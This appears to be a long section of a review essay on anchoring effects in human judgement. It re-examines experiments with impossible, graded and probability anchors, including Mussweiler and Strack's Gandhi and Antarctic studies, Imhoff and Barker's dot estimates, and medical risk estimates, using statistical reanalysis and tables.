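A later experiment, described in Sleeth-Keppler's (2004) University of Maryland doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Anchor-Based Semantic Priming on Judgmental Anchoring*, tested which kind of knowledge people had used. In 2000, Mussweiler and Strack asked people to compare the length of the Mississippi with a plausible or an impossible anchor. People were faster at estimating the length of the longest river on Earth after an impossible anchor, and faster at estimating the length of the Mississippi after a plausible one. Mussweiler and Strack call knowledge about rivers in general category knowledge, and knowledge about the Mississippi itself exemplar knowledge.

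Sleeth-Keppler offers a simpler explanation of the response times. To decide whether the Elbe is longer or shorter than 890 kilometres, people may first have to estimate its length. They then already have an answer when the experimenter asks the absolute question. People can reject 45,000 kilometres without an estimate, so they still have to make one when asked for the length. This would produce the same response times even if the comparison had not made any facts selectively accessible.

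The Mississippi experiment is harder to explain this way, because an estimate of the Mississippi's length would not help anyone answer a question about the longest river. But the experiment mainly shows how people answer the comparative question. A supporter of insufficient adjustment or numeric priming could agree that people use category knowledge to reject an absurd anchor, and still disagree with Mussweiler and Strack about why the anchor then influences the estimate.

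### Adjustment followed by a test

Under selective accessibility alone, an impossible anchor would have little effect on the estimate, so Mussweiler and Strack combined it with insufficient adjustment. In the combined account, a person who is asked whether Gandhi was older or younger than 214 first moves down to the highest age they find plausible, say 95. They then test whether Gandhi could have been 95, recall facts that fit, such as his frailty in late photographs, and might estimate 80.

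Like insufficient adjustment alone, the account predicts a plateau for impossible anchors, so someone who starts from 271 should give the same estimate as someone who starts from another impossibly high number. It also predicts that the plateau will be higher than the estimates people give after an ordinary plausible anchor, because the edge of the plausible range is a more extreme value to test.

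In 2001 Mussweiler and Strack tested the first prediction directly by giving different groups two impossible anchors on the same side of the belief. One experiment was about Gandhi's age and the other about the temperature in the Antarctic, and both also used plausible anchors.

| Target | Anchors | Change in estimate per unit of anchor | Approximate difference between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
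| Gandhi's age | 61 and 86 years | 0.30 | 7 or 8 years higher after 86 |
| Gandhi's age | 214 and 271 years | −0.04 | 2 years lower after 271 |
| Antarctic temperature | −43 and −17°C | 0.63 | 16 degrees warmer after −17 |
| Antarctic temperature | 700 and 900°C | about −0.01 | 2 degrees colder after 900 |

Estimates varied closely with the anchor when it was plausible but hardly at all when it was impossible. Mussweiler and Strack took the similar estimates after the two impossible anchors as evidence that people had adjusted to the same edge of the range of plausible values.

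Each group had only 15 to 28 people, so a real difference could exist even where the result wasn't statistically significant. With 20 people per group, an experiment would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three. The size of the difference that the data can exclude is therefore more informative than the lack of significance.

If estimates of Gandhi's age varied as much as they did among people who saw an anchor of 140 in Sleeth-Keppler's later experiment, their standard deviation was about 18 years. With 20 people per group, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would then run from 14 years lower after the anchor of 271 to 9 years higher. If estimates had kept rising by 0.30 years per year of anchor, they would have been 17 years higher, so the experiment is good evidence against a straight line with that slope. A rise of 0.10 years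 per year of anchor would have added only 6 years, which the experiment could easily have missed.

The test is weak partly because 271 is only 27 per cent more than 214. If estimates rose with the logarithm of the anchor, at the rate observed between 61 and 86, the step from 214 to 271 would add about 5 years, which also lies inside the confidence interval. Anchors of 200 and 20,000 years would have made a much stronger test.

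The Antarctic experiment covers a far wider range. People gave about the same estimates after 700°C and 900°C as they did after −17°C. If people believed the temperature was roughly −30°C, the midpoint of the plausible anchors, then 700°C is 56 times as far from their belief as −17°C is. Any growth in the shift over that distance must have been extremely slow to go unnoticed. This is the clearest evidence from impossible anchors that the shift doesn't keep growing.

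But the same result goes against the combined account's second prediction. People regarded −17°C as plausible, so the edge of their range should have been warmer than that, perhaps around freezing. At the rate of 0.63 degrees per degree of anchor, testing 0°C should then have led to an estimate about 11 degrees warmer than considering −17°C did. The plausible anchors suggest a standard deviation of about 13 degrees in people's unanchored estimates, so a comparison between two groups of 20 would have a margin of error of about 8 degrees. The experiment should probably have detected an 11-degree difference, but there was hardly any difference.

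Sleeth-Keppler summarises both experiments as showing larger estimates after impossible anchors than after plausible ones. For the Antarctic, this is true only when the two plausible groups are averaged. The people who considered −43°C pull that average down by about 8 degrees.

A defender of the combined account could reply that many people's plausible range for the Antarctic ends near −17°C, or that a value at the edge of the range influences people less than an anchor they can take seriously. Estimates might also peak at an anchor between −17°C and 700°C, such as 0°C or 10°C, but Mussweiler and Strack tested none in that range. The 1997 experiment did include one, and its result is discouraging for the account. After an anchor of 45°C, the mean estimate was −37.2°C, about the same as after the low plausible anchor of −43°C. If 45°C produces estimates no warmer than −43°C does, it is strange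 that 700°C produces estimates as warm as −17°C does. The most likely explanation is that groups of this size give unstable results.

### Which words come to mind after an impossible anchor

Sleeth-Keppler repeated the Gandhi question with 111 students at the University of Maryland, using the four anchors from 1997. He told the students that a mechanism like a wheel of fortune had selected the numbers. Their estimates were more orderly than the German ones.

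| Anchor (years) | Mean estimate (years) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 65.5 | 18.8 |
| 64 | 72.5 | 14.7 |
| 79 | 81.4 | 11.2 |
| 140 | 88.2 | 17.8 |

Estimates rose most steeply between anchors of 64 and 79, by 0.60 years per year of anchor, compared with 0.13 between 9 and 64 and 0.11 between 79 and 140. A plateau could explain the slower rise above 79. If estimates kept rising at 0.60 until the anchor reached about 90 and then stopped, the group that saw 140 would give the mean observed. Steadily diminishing growth would fit just as well, because the experiment had only one impossible anchor on each side.

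The impossible anchors produced a significantly larger gap between estimates than the plausible anchors did, 23 years against 9. The separate effects at the high and low ends are uncertain. Estimates were 7 years higher after the anchor of 140 than after 79, but with about 28 people in each group, the margin of error is about 8 years. The estimate after 140 is also more than 20 years higher than Strack and Mussweiler found with the same anchor. The students in the two studies came from different countries and may have started with different ideas about Gandhi, which is another reason to measure belief in each experiment.

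The experiment was mainly meant to find out what the anchors brought to mind. Between the comparative and absolute questions, the students did the kind of word-recognition task that Mussweiler and Strack had used with car prices. Some words related to old age, such as "elderly" and "ancient", and others to youth, such as "infant" and "junior". Sleeth-Keppler compared each student's speed on these words with their speed on neutral words and non-words.

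Impossible anchors activated the matching words more strongly than plausible ones did. Students recognised words about old age about 10 per cent faster than their baseline after an anchor of 79, and 12 per cent faster after 140. They recognised words about youth 12 per cent faster after 64 and 14 per cent faster after 9. The differences were small, but the overall pattern was statistically significant.

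Sleeth-Keppler concludes that people translate the anchor into a general idea such as "old" or "very old", which directly influences their estimate. Impossible anchors have larger effects because they suggest more extreme ideas. This explains a plateau without assuming that people adjust from the anchor. Ages of 140 and 240 both mean "very old", so they lead to similar estimates, which reflect the age people associate with a very old person.

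His second experiment showed that a general idea of length can change estimates even when people see no anchor. Thirty-one students did a word-recognition task containing words such as "lengthy" and "extended", or words such as "short" and "compact", or did no such task. They then estimated the length of a whale. The mean estimate was 91 feet after the words about length, 45 feet after the words about shortness, and 50 feet without the task. There were only about ten people per group, and the words about shortness made no reliable difference.

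The word-recognition results do not rule out Mussweiler and Strack's theory. They propose that an impossible anchor brings few facts about the target to mind, and Sleeth-Keppler's words were not specific to Gandhi. Someone who rejects 140 by thinking about the oldest people who ever lived would also recognise "elderly" quickly. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need words that relate to Gandhi as an old man but not to old people generally.

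Sleeth-Keppler lists several experiments by Mussweiler and Strack in which impossible anchors had larger effects than plausible ones, and one exception by Wegener, Petty and Detweiler-Bedell in which extreme anchors had less influence.

### Looking for the adjustment

The combined account holds only if people move from the anchor to the edge of their range. Röseler and colleagues looked for this movement in the time-pressure experiments, but did not find that people with less time stayed closer to the anchor.

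The four experiments used different tasks. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, half of them with a limit of about two minutes for the whole list. The limit cut the typical time from 266 seconds to 124. The gap between estimates after high and low anchors was 1,629 kilometres with the limit and 1,507 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, 368 people answered questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's study, such as the height of the tallest redwood. Those limited to seven seconds per question took 4.2 seconds on average and the others took 9.9, but both groups showed about the same anchoring effect.

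The other two experiments are less informative because neither produced the usual anchoring effect. In one, 290 people marked the distances between cities on a line, with 4 to 22 seconds for each, and their estimates moved away from the anchors. In the other, 60 people chose between two possible counts of a letter in a grid, and the anchors made no reliable difference. Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

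Röseler and colleagues conclude that people do not adjust steadily in one direction, and that psychologists should discard the current version of the theory. They suggest that people may move back and forth before settling on an answer. They acknowledge that adjustment might be too fast for their time limits to interrupt.

None of their anchors was impossible. The river anchors, for example, were half or twice the true length. Mussweiler and Strack invoke adjustment only for anchors outside the plausible range, so the combined account could still hold despite these results. Impossible anchors would make a sharper test. If people adjust step by step from 214 or 271 years, some of those who have to answer early should give ages that no human has reached, and the group that started from 271 should give higher ages than the group that started from 214. If people can instead jump straight to a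 reasonable age, neither should happen.

Röseler and colleagues also consider selective accessibility, the other half of the combined account, falsified, citing Harris and colleagues (2019) and Štěpán Bahník (2021). Bahník found, as his paper's title states, that anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value. This contradicts the step in which people recall facts that fit the number they are testing. The combined account needs that step for impossible anchors as well as plausible ones, because the edge of the range is supposed to work as a new anchor.

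These objections concern the explanation of the plateau, not the finding that estimates were similar after anchors of 700°C and 900°C. Sleeth-Keppler's "very old" account and a direct jump to a reasonable value could each explain that similarity without gradual adjustment or a search for facts about the Antarctic.

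## Experiments that vary the anchor in many small steps

Mussweiler and Strack's Antarctic experiment can't show where between −17°C and 700°C estimates stopped rising. Anchors spaced in small steps fill such gaps. Each step may have few answers and a noisy average, but a curve fitted through all the steps uses every answer, and the experimenter doesn't have to guess in advance where the curve will bend.

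### Fitting a cubic curve

Cubic regression is one way to test for a bend. If *x* is the anchor's distance, positive for high anchors and negative for low ones, the fitted curve is

estimate = a + bx + cx² + dx³

The linear coefficient *b* is the slope at the centre. The quadratic coefficient *c* captures differences between high and low anchors, because x² bends the curve the same way on both sides. The cubic coefficient *d* captures a change in slope that is the same on both sides. If *c* and *d* are zero, the curve is a straight line. If *b* is positive and *d* is negative, each extra unit of distance adds less than the one before.

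When *c* is zero, such a curve peaks at a distance of √(b / −3d). The shift returns to zero at about 1.7 times that distance, and beyond that the curve shows contrast, a shift away from the anchor. A peak far outside the range of tested anchors suggests diminishing growth, a peak well inside it suggests a reversal, and a peak near its edge suggests levelling off.

The last of these inferences is shaky, because a cubic curve cannot stay flat. Suppose the anchors extend to 400 units on each side, and estimates rise in a straight line until the anchor is 240 units away, then stay flat. The best-fitting cubic peaks at about 330 units and then falls by about 7 per cent. If estimates instead never stop rising, but each further 100 units adds only about 60 per cent as much as the previous 100, the best-fitting cubic peaks at about 350 units. A negative cubic coefficient is therefore good evidence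 against a straight line, but a peak near the edge of the tested range could come from either a plateau or diminishing growth.

### Estimating dots beside a second picture

Imhoff and Barker fitted cubic curves in three experiments in which people estimated the number of dots in a picture. The target picture had between 490 and 510 dots, too many to count comfortably. A second picture next to it had up to 400 more or fewer dots.

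In Study 1, 160 people in Cologne saw the pictures without any written numbers. The number of dots in the second picture varied in steps of 10, which gave 81 levels, and each person saw every level four times. Before each estimate, participants indicated which picture was the target, and Imhoff and Barker dropped the trials where they chose wrongly. They also converted each person's estimates into standard deviations from that person's average, so that people whose answers varied widely would not dominate the results.

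The more dots the second picture had, the lower people's estimates for the target were, and the relation was linear. The linear coefficient was −15.43 (95 per cent confidence interval −18.71 to −12.15), and neither the quadratic nor the cubic term was distinguishable from zero. These coefficients come from orthogonal polynomials, which are versions of x, x² and x³ adjusted to be uncorrelated with each other, so they can't be read as a change per dot. Each additional 100 dots in the second picture lowered estimates by about 0.03 standard deviations.

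Study 2 added a caption stating the number of dots in the second picture. The 803 online participants each made 41 estimates. Half saw one set of distances and half saw a set that fell in between, so the experiment kept its 81 levels. With the caption, estimates moved towards the second picture's number. The linear coefficient was 45.05 (39.93 to 50.17) and the cubic coefficient was −8.21 (−10.40 to −6.03). According to Imhoff and Barker, estimates rose until the difference reached around 300 dots and then remained stable.

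In Study 3, which was preregistered, they randomly assigned 650 people to see the pictures with or without the caption. Without the caption, the line was straight again, with a linear coefficient of −0.089 per 100 dots and a cubic coefficient of 0.000. With the caption, the linear coefficient was 0.137 (0.107 to 0.168) and the cubic coefficient was −0.002 (−0.004 to −0.001). An additional analysis of Study 2 in the same units, which also accounts for each person's previous answer, gives a linear coefficient of 0.164 and a cubic coefficient of −0.005.

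The table shows the shifts, in standard deviations of a person's own estimates, that these coefficients imply when the second picture has more dots than the target.

| Extra dots in the second picture | Study 2, with caption | Study 3, with caption | Study 3, without caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.26 | −0.18 |
| 300 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.27 |
| 400 | 0.34 | 0.42 | −0.36 |

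Both experiments with captions are evidence against a straight line, and so against the purely linear version of scale distortion. Study 3 replicated the bend found in Study 2 but not the levelling off at 300. The fitted curve peaks at about 330 dots in Study 2, but in Study 3 it is still rising at 400 and would peak at about 480, beyond any number that participants saw. The confidence interval for the cubic coefficient in Study 3 is wide enough for the peak to fall anywhere from about 340 to 680 dots. A curve that rises more and more slowly would fit both experiments.

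High and low anchors had effects of about the same size, since the quadratic term was close to zero in both studies. If estimates rose with the logarithm of the anchor, going from 100 to 500 would change them 2.7 times as much as going from 500 to 900. Distance in dots therefore describes the results better than distance in ratios over this range.

### Why the dot estimates might level off

Imhoff and Barker consider the flattening compatible with insufficient adjustment. But they didn't ask participants which values they considered plausible, so we can't tell whether the effect flattens near the edge of the plausible range. They also measured the anchor's distance from the actual number of dots in the target, which may differ from the number people would have guessed if they had seen the target alone.

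They offer another explanation, in which an extreme number carries less weight and the picture's opposite effect becomes noticeable. In Study 3, the picture alone lowered estimates by 0.089 standard deviations per 100 extra dots. If it had the same effect when it had a caption, the number must have had a stronger effect than the net result suggests. As a rough calculation, adding the picture's effect back to the results of Study 2 gives shifts of 0.25, 0.47, 0.62 and 0.69 at the four distances in the table. The curve still bends, but it no longer has a plateau.

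This assumes that the picture's effect is equally strong with a caption and that the standard deviations are comparable between groups. Imhoff and Barker think the caption completely overrode the picture next to it. But the number never appeared without the picture, so the experiments cannot separate the two effects. There is some evidence that pictures with captions still had an influence, because people's estimates moved away from the second picture from the previous trial. In Study 2, a difference of 800 dots in that earlier picture changed the next estimate by about 0.22 standard deviations.

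When each person saw many anchors, their estimates also moved towards their own previous answer, which acted as another anchor. Imhoff and Barker point out that extreme numbers are, on average, further from that previous answer than moderate ones are. Part of the apparent effect of distance from the target could be an effect of distance from the previous answer. Giving each person only one anchor would avoid this problem but would require far more people.

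Removing some answers probably matters less. In Study 2, Imhoff and Barker excluded estimates below 100 or above 900. Excluding the highest estimates could artificially flatten a curve, because high anchors produce more of them, but the exclusions made up only 0.5 per cent of trials. In Study 3, they removed the 6.4 per cent of trials in which the estimate exceeded the largest number of dots in any second picture. More of these trials came from the group without captions, but the main results were similar when they were kept in.

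The task also differs from the standard anchoring procedure. Participants did not answer a comparative question about the number, and the number was true. If someone can see that a picture with 900 dots has nearly twice as many dots as the target, they have good reason to guess about 500. Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, the caption helps people estimate the count, so they may discount it less.

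The anchors ranged from 93 to 901, all possible dot counts for a picture of this kind, so the results can't confirm the plateau for impossible anchors. They also can't rule out a reversal at greater distances, like the one Barker and Imhoff found in 2021 when people judged faces. Extending the fitted curve doesn't help. The Study 2 coefficients imply contrast once the difference exceeds about 570 dots, but a second picture with 570 fewer dots than the target would have to contain a negative number of dots.

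### Dates made from telephone numbers

An older demonstration avoids several of these problems. Chapman and Johnson describe how Russo and Shoemaker (1989) had college-educated people add 400 to the last three digits of their telephone number and treat the result as a date. They said whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after that date, then estimated the year of the defeat. The anchors could fall anywhere from 400 to 1399, and participants could see that their anchor had nothing to do with Attila.

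Chapman and Johnson plot the average answer against the anchor and report a strong influence. They don't say whether it weakened for later dates. They also don't mention a calibration group, so their results can show how steeply answers rise with the anchor but not how the shift depends on the anchor's distance from belief.

### Surveys with graded prices

Economists use contingent valuation surveys to put a price on public goods such as clean beaches. Interviewers often ask whether a person would pay a stated amount, and they vary that amount in steps from person to person. If the interviewer then asks for the most the person would pay, the stated amount can act as an anchor.

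*Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods* (Green, Jacowitz and colleagues, 1998) tested the effect of five anchors, set at the 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles of a calibration group's answers. Visitors to a San Francisco science museum answered questions such as how much they would pay to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills and how tall the tallest redwood is. Anchoring was strong, and similar for willingness to pay and factual estimates.

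*Testing and Calibrating the Measurement of Nonmarket Values for Oil Spills* (Hanemann and Krosnick, 2006) reports the calibration group's average answers. The shift and proportional pull at the two ends of the series can be calculated from these averages.

| Question | Average without anchor | Anchor | Average estimate | Shift towards anchor | Proportional pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabirds | $64 | $5 | $20 | $44 | 0.74 |
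| Seabirds | $64 | $400 | $143 | $79 | 0.24 |
| Tallest redwood | 491 ft | 180 ft | 282 ft | 209 ft | 0.67 |
| Tallest redwood | 491 ft | 1,200 ft | 844 ft | 353 ft | 0.50 |

On both questions, the more distant anchor produced the larger shift and the smaller proportional pull. But as with the Mississippi anchors, one anchor is low and the other high, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance. The baselines are also uncertain. Hanemann and Krosnick give the redwood baseline a standard deviation of 108 feet.

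Green and colleagues also concluded that yes-or-no price questions lead researchers to overestimate what people would pay. Hanemann and Krosnick dispute this, arguing that the overestimate comes from how researchers calculate averages when the prices are far apart. Their objection doesn't apply to the shifts in people's own estimates after an anchor.

Their report also includes an experiment at Ohio State University that used six anchors, ranging from the 8th to the 92nd percentile of an earlier sample's answers. It measured anchoring by people's answers to the comparative question. In the earlier sample, 8 per cent of people gave an answer above the 92nd-percentile anchor, so if anchors had no influence, 8 per cent should say that the true value is greater than that anchor. A larger share suggests that the anchor has shifted people's beliefs upwards.

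The next table gives the results for questions people knew little about, such as the speed of a house cat. The last column converts the percentages into a shift in the average belief, assuming that beliefs are normally distributed and that the anchor doesn't change their spread. Negative shifts are downwards.

| Anchor's percentile | Expected to say "greater" (%) | Said "greater" (%) | Difference (points) | Implied shift (standard deviations) |
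|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92 | 82 | −10 | −0.49 |
| 18 | 82 | 78 | −4 | −0.14 |
| 38 | 62 | 66 | 4 | 0.11 |
| 62 | 38 | 56 | 18 | 0.46 |
| 82 | 18 | 46 | 28 | 0.82 |
| 92 | 8 | 36 | 28 | 1.05 |

The effect in percentage points levels off between the two highest anchors, but the implied shift keeps rising, by about 0.55 standard deviations for each standard deviation added to the anchor. This rise is nearly linear across the full range of anchors. The percentages level off because they measure how many people place the target beyond the anchor, which requires a more extreme estimate as the anchor moves out. With an impossible anchor, almost nobody would say "greater", so the difference would be close to zero even if people's estimates had moved a long way.

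The straight line covers only anchors within about 1.4 standard deviations of the middle of the earlier sample's answers, so the relationship could still bend further out. The line also implies that an anchor exactly in the middle would have raised beliefs by about 0.3 standard deviations rather than leaving them unchanged, which suggests that the two samples differed or that the question itself pushed answers up. Hanemann and Krosnick also report results for facts that people know about themselves, such as how many siblings they have. Anchors should hardly affect such answers, but the gaps between expected and actual percentages reached 25 points, so some of the differences on the harder questions may also have nothing to do with anchoring.

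## Experiments on probability judgements

Probabilities range only from 0 to 100 per cent. If someone believes that an event has a 40 per cent chance, no anchor can be more than 60 percentage points away. Even an anchor of 99 per cent is far less extreme than an anchor of 900°C for the temperature in the Antarctic, so experiments on probabilities cannot test the plateau that Mussweiler and Strack found with impossible anchors.

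People's plausible ranges can also cover much of the probability scale. Someone whose best guess is 40 per cent might accept anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Most anchors then fall inside the range, where the theory of insufficient adjustment makes no clear prediction, and few lie far enough outside it to show a plateau in the anchor's effect.

### Percentage points and log-odds

Distance on this scale has two common measures. One is the number of percentage points between the anchor and the belief. The other is the difference in their log-odds. For a probability *p*, written as a fraction,

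log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, 10 per cent has log-odds of −2.2, and 90 per cent has log-odds of 2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so an anchor can be any distance from a belief on this scale.

The relative distances of two anchors from a belief can depend heavily on whether they are measured in percentage points or log-odds. From a belief of 10 per cent, an anchor of 1 per cent is 9 points away and an anchor of 90 per cent is 80 points away, about nine times as far. In log-odds the distances are 2.4 and 4.4, so the high anchor is less than twice as far away as the low one.

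The relationship between an anchor's distance and its effect can also be curved on one measure and straight on another. The table shows two invented people who both start from a belief of 10 per cent. Anna always moves a fifth of the way to the anchor in percentage points, and Ben always moves three tenths of the way in log-odds.

| Anchor (%) | Distance (points) | Distance (log-odds) | Anna's estimate (%) | Ben's estimate (%) |
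|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| 30 | 20 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| 50 | 40 | 2.2 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| 90 | 80 | 4.4 | 26.0 | 29.3 |
| 99 | 89 | 6.8 | 27.8 | 46.0 |

Anna's and Ben's estimates each follow a straight line on one scale and a curve on the other. In points, Ben's shift jumps from 19 to 36 between the anchors of 90 and 99, as if the effect accelerated. In log-odds, moving from the anchor of 90 to 99 adds 2.4 units to the distance from Anna's belief but moves her estimate by only 0.09, which looks like a plateau. Ben also seems to respond more to low anchors in points, with a proportional pull of 0.54 for the anchor of 1 and 0.24 for the anchor of 90. In log-odds, his pull is 0.3 for both.

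Anna and Ben give almost the same answers to anchors of 30 and 50. Percentage points and log-odds are nearly proportional around the middle of the scale, where one percentage point equals about 0.04 log-odds units at 50 per cent and 0.06 at 20 per cent. At 1 per cent, it equals about 1 unit. The choice of measure therefore matters most for very likely and very unlikely events.

Whether to measure an anchor's effect in log-odds or percentage points depends on how anchors work. Log-odds are the natural choice if an anchor works by bringing facts to mind, because under Bayes' rule a given piece of evidence changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting belief. Percentage points may fit better if an anchor changes how people use the numbers on the response scale, as scale distortion proposes.

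Log-odds have practical drawbacks too. An answer of 0 per cent has no finite log-odds, so researchers must drop it or replace it with a small number. Replacing it with 0.5 per cent gives log-odds of −5.3, while 0.01 per cent gives −9.2. Researchers also can't convert a published average exactly into average log-odds. Answers of 1 and 50 per cent average 25.5 per cent, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 9 per cent.

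### The chance of nuclear war

Most anchoring questions concern facts that people have rarely thought about, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Plous tested whether anchors also affect a belief that people care about, the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. In a study that he published in 1989 and describes in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, he surveyed more than 2,000 people between January 1985 and May 1987, using several versions of the questionnaire. Before estimating the chance of war, some people said whether it was greater or less than 1 per cent. Others compared it with 90 per cent, or 99 per cent in one version. A third group estimated the chance without an anchor.

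In every version, people who saw 1 per cent gave lower estimates than the group without an anchor, and people who saw 90 or 99 per cent gave higher ones. The effect did not differ significantly between questions about war happening and war not happening, and it did not seem to depend on how much people knew or worried about nuclear war.

Plous's later account gives only the direction of these differences, so we can't calculate the shift or the proportional pull on either side. Comparing the versions with 90 and 99 per cent anchors could help show how distance matters, but Plous doesn't report them separately. The 99 per cent anchor is only 9 percentage points further from any belief below 90 per cent, but 2.4 units further in log-odds. If estimates were the same after both anchors, that would suggest that percentage points are the better measure of distance or that the effect had levelled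 off.

He says that extreme anchors produce the largest effects, and he recommends countering one by imagining another that is "equally extreme in the opposite direction". Applying that advice to probabilities requires choosing a measure of distance. If someone believes 10 per cent and hears 90 per cent, the opposite anchor would be −70 per cent when distance is measured in percentage points, which is impossible, but about 1 in 730 when it is measured in log-odds.

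Plous also cites a 1989 study by Wright and Anderson as evidence that paying people for accuracy doesn't remove anchoring. Chapman and Johnson list the same study among those showing that anchors affect probability estimates. Neither source gives the study's anchors or results, so we can't tell from them how the effect changed with distance.

### Patients' and doctors' estimates of risk

In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) used anchors of 1 and 90 per cent in two medical experiments. In the first, HIV-positive patients in New York imagined that a condom had broken during sex with an HIV-negative partner, and estimated the chance that the partner would become infected. Among the 81 patients analysed, the average estimate was 43 per cent after the low anchor and 64 per cent after the high one.

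In the second experiment, family doctors in Iowa read about a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain and shortness of breath. Some of her test results suggested a pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lungs, and others made one less likely. On average, the doctors estimated the chance of an embolism at 23 per cent after the low anchor and 53 per cent after the high anchor.

The anchoring index is 0.24 for the patients and 0.34 for the doctors. The standardised effects differ more, at about 0.6 for patients and 1.1 for doctors. These are based on standard deviations within each group of about 35 points among patients and 27 among doctors, calculated from the test statistics. Brewer and colleagues think the patients' answers were probably just less reliable, and warn against concluding that doctors are more susceptible to anchors.

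Neither experiment had a group without an anchor, so the results fit very different accounts of how distance changes an anchor's effect. If doctors who saw no anchor would have said 30 per cent, the proportional pull was 0.24 for the low anchor and 0.38 for the high one, which was twice as far away. With a baseline of 45 per cent, the anchors would be about equally distant, but the pull would be 0.50 for the low one and 0.18 for the high one. With a baseline of 34 per cent, both pulls would be 0.34, as expected if the effect grows in proportion to distance.

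Brewer and colleagues did not tell the participants that the anchors were random, and a doctor might reasonably take a figure in a medical survey as a hint. They also tested whether doctors would resist the anchor if they expected to be held accountable for their judgement. They told some doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their responses, and asked them to justify their answers in writing. This group's average estimates were 21 per cent after the low anchor and 54 per cent after the high anchor, compared with 24 and 53 per cent among the other doctors.

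The participants also made treatment choices, which Brewer and colleagues scored by how aggressive they were. Patients could recommend anything from doing nothing to preventive HIV drugs, and doctors could choose anything from waiting to hospital treatment. People who gave higher probabilities chose more aggressive treatment, but the anchors had no significant effect on these choices.

The evidence for this last result is stronger for doctors than for patients. If an anchor affects treatment only by changing the probability a person states, its expected effect on treatment is its effect on the stated probability multiplied by the relation between stated probability and treatment. In standardised units, this is 0.29 × 0.35 = 0.10 for patients and 0.51 × 0.33 = 0.17 for doctors. The observed effects were −0.10 for patients (rough 95 per cent confidence interval −0.32 to 0.12) and −0.01 for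 doctors (−0.16 to 0.14). The patients' results are therefore compatible with the expected effect, while the doctors' results narrowly exclude it.

Among people who stated the same probability, those who had seen the high anchor chose less aggressive treatment. Brewer and colleagues favour a form of scale distortion as the explanation. They suggest that an anchor of 90 per cent magnifies the part of the scale around it, which draws estimates upwards, but also makes a risk of 50 per cent feel smaller, so treatment seems less urgent. The higher estimate and the weaker sense of risk then cancel out.

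The journal's editor offered a simpler explanation. People who worry more may both state higher probabilities and want more treatment. The relation would then not be causal, so changing the stated probability would not change how much treatment they want. Comparing people who stated the same probability would also be misleading, because someone who said 50 per cent after the low anchor probably worries more than someone who said so after the high one.

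Under either explanation, a shift in the stated probability can be larger than any change in what people are prepared to do. Stated probabilities and decisions might therefore follow differently shaped curves as the anchor's distance increases. Brewer and colleagues used two anchors, which are too few to show the shape of either curve.

### Troops in Yugoslavia and a Republican president

Chapman and Johnson used less extreme anchors, 30 and 70 per cent, in one of the experiments they published in 1999. In spring 1993 they asked 172 students in Chicago how likely it was that the United States would send troops to the former Yugoslavia for military action within a year. Before estimating, some students wrote a reason that fitted the anchor, some wrote a reason against it, and some wrote nothing.

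| Reason written before the estimate | Average after 30% | Average after 70% | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 53.5% | 0.60 |
| One that fits the anchor | 28.8% | 46.0% | 0.43 |
| One against the anchor | 35.3% | 41.5% | 0.15 |

A reason against the anchor greatly reduced its effect, while a reason that fitted it made no significant difference. Chapman and Johnson infer that people think of fitting reasons anyway and seldom look for opposing ones. They add that an anchor of 90 per cent should bring to mind more numerous or more extreme reasons to expect troops than an anchor of 70 per cent does, and that an anchor of 10 per cent should do the same for reasons against. The shift would then grow with the anchor's distance from belief. The persuasion account suggests that the shift would instead shrink once the anchor is far enough away. If 90 per cent strikes people as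 absurd, they may think of objections without prompting, and even one objection greatly reduced the anchor's effect in this experiment. Chapman and Johnson didn't test anchors of 10 or 90 per cent.

This experiment had no calibration group either, so the average of 29.5 per cent after the "low" anchor of 30 could mean that the anchor lowered estimates, left them unchanged or raised them.

Another experiment in the same paper used anchors ranging from 0 to 99 per cent. During the 1996 presidential primaries, students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and treated them as a percentage. They compared the chance of a Republican winning the election with that number, then estimated the chance. The analysis included 190 students. For each point added to the anchor, estimates rose by 0.31 points among students who wrote no reason, 0.27 among those who wrote a reason that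 fitted the anchor, and 0.11 among those who wrote a reason against it.

Only 15 per cent of the students said the anchor was informative. Their estimates rose by 0.54 points per point of anchor, compared with 0.18 for everyone else. This fits the idea that an anchor affects people more when they take it as a hint, but the 0.54 figure comes from just 28 students, and a similar experiment on lottery prices suggested the opposite. The anchor also had a significant effect on the students who called it uninformative, which conversational inference alone does not explain.

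This experiment used enough anchors that it could have revealed a curve, but Chapman and Johnson report only straight lines, and the sample was too small to detect a curve reliably. If everyone's belief was about 50 per cent and estimates stopped moving once the anchor was 25 points away, a curve with the same average slope would stay within about 4 points of a straight line, while individual answers varied around the line by about 18 points. A cubic curve fitted to the answers of the roughly 72 students who wrote no reason would detect this plateau only about one time in six. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require nearly 600 people.

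Comparing the experiments gives a hint of a bend. In the table, the log-odds figures come from group averages and are therefore approximate.

| Judgement | Anchors (%) | Gap between estimates (points) | Index in points | Index in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troops sent to Yugoslavia | 30 and 70 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| HIV infection | 1 and 90 | 21 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 1 and 90 | 30 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

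The medical anchors were more than twice as far apart as the Yugoslavia anchors in percentage points and four times as far apart in log-odds, yet the gaps between estimates were similar. We would expect this if an anchor's effect grew quickly with distance near a person's belief and slowly further out. But the students, patients and doctors answered different questions, and the doctors had a detailed case to consider.

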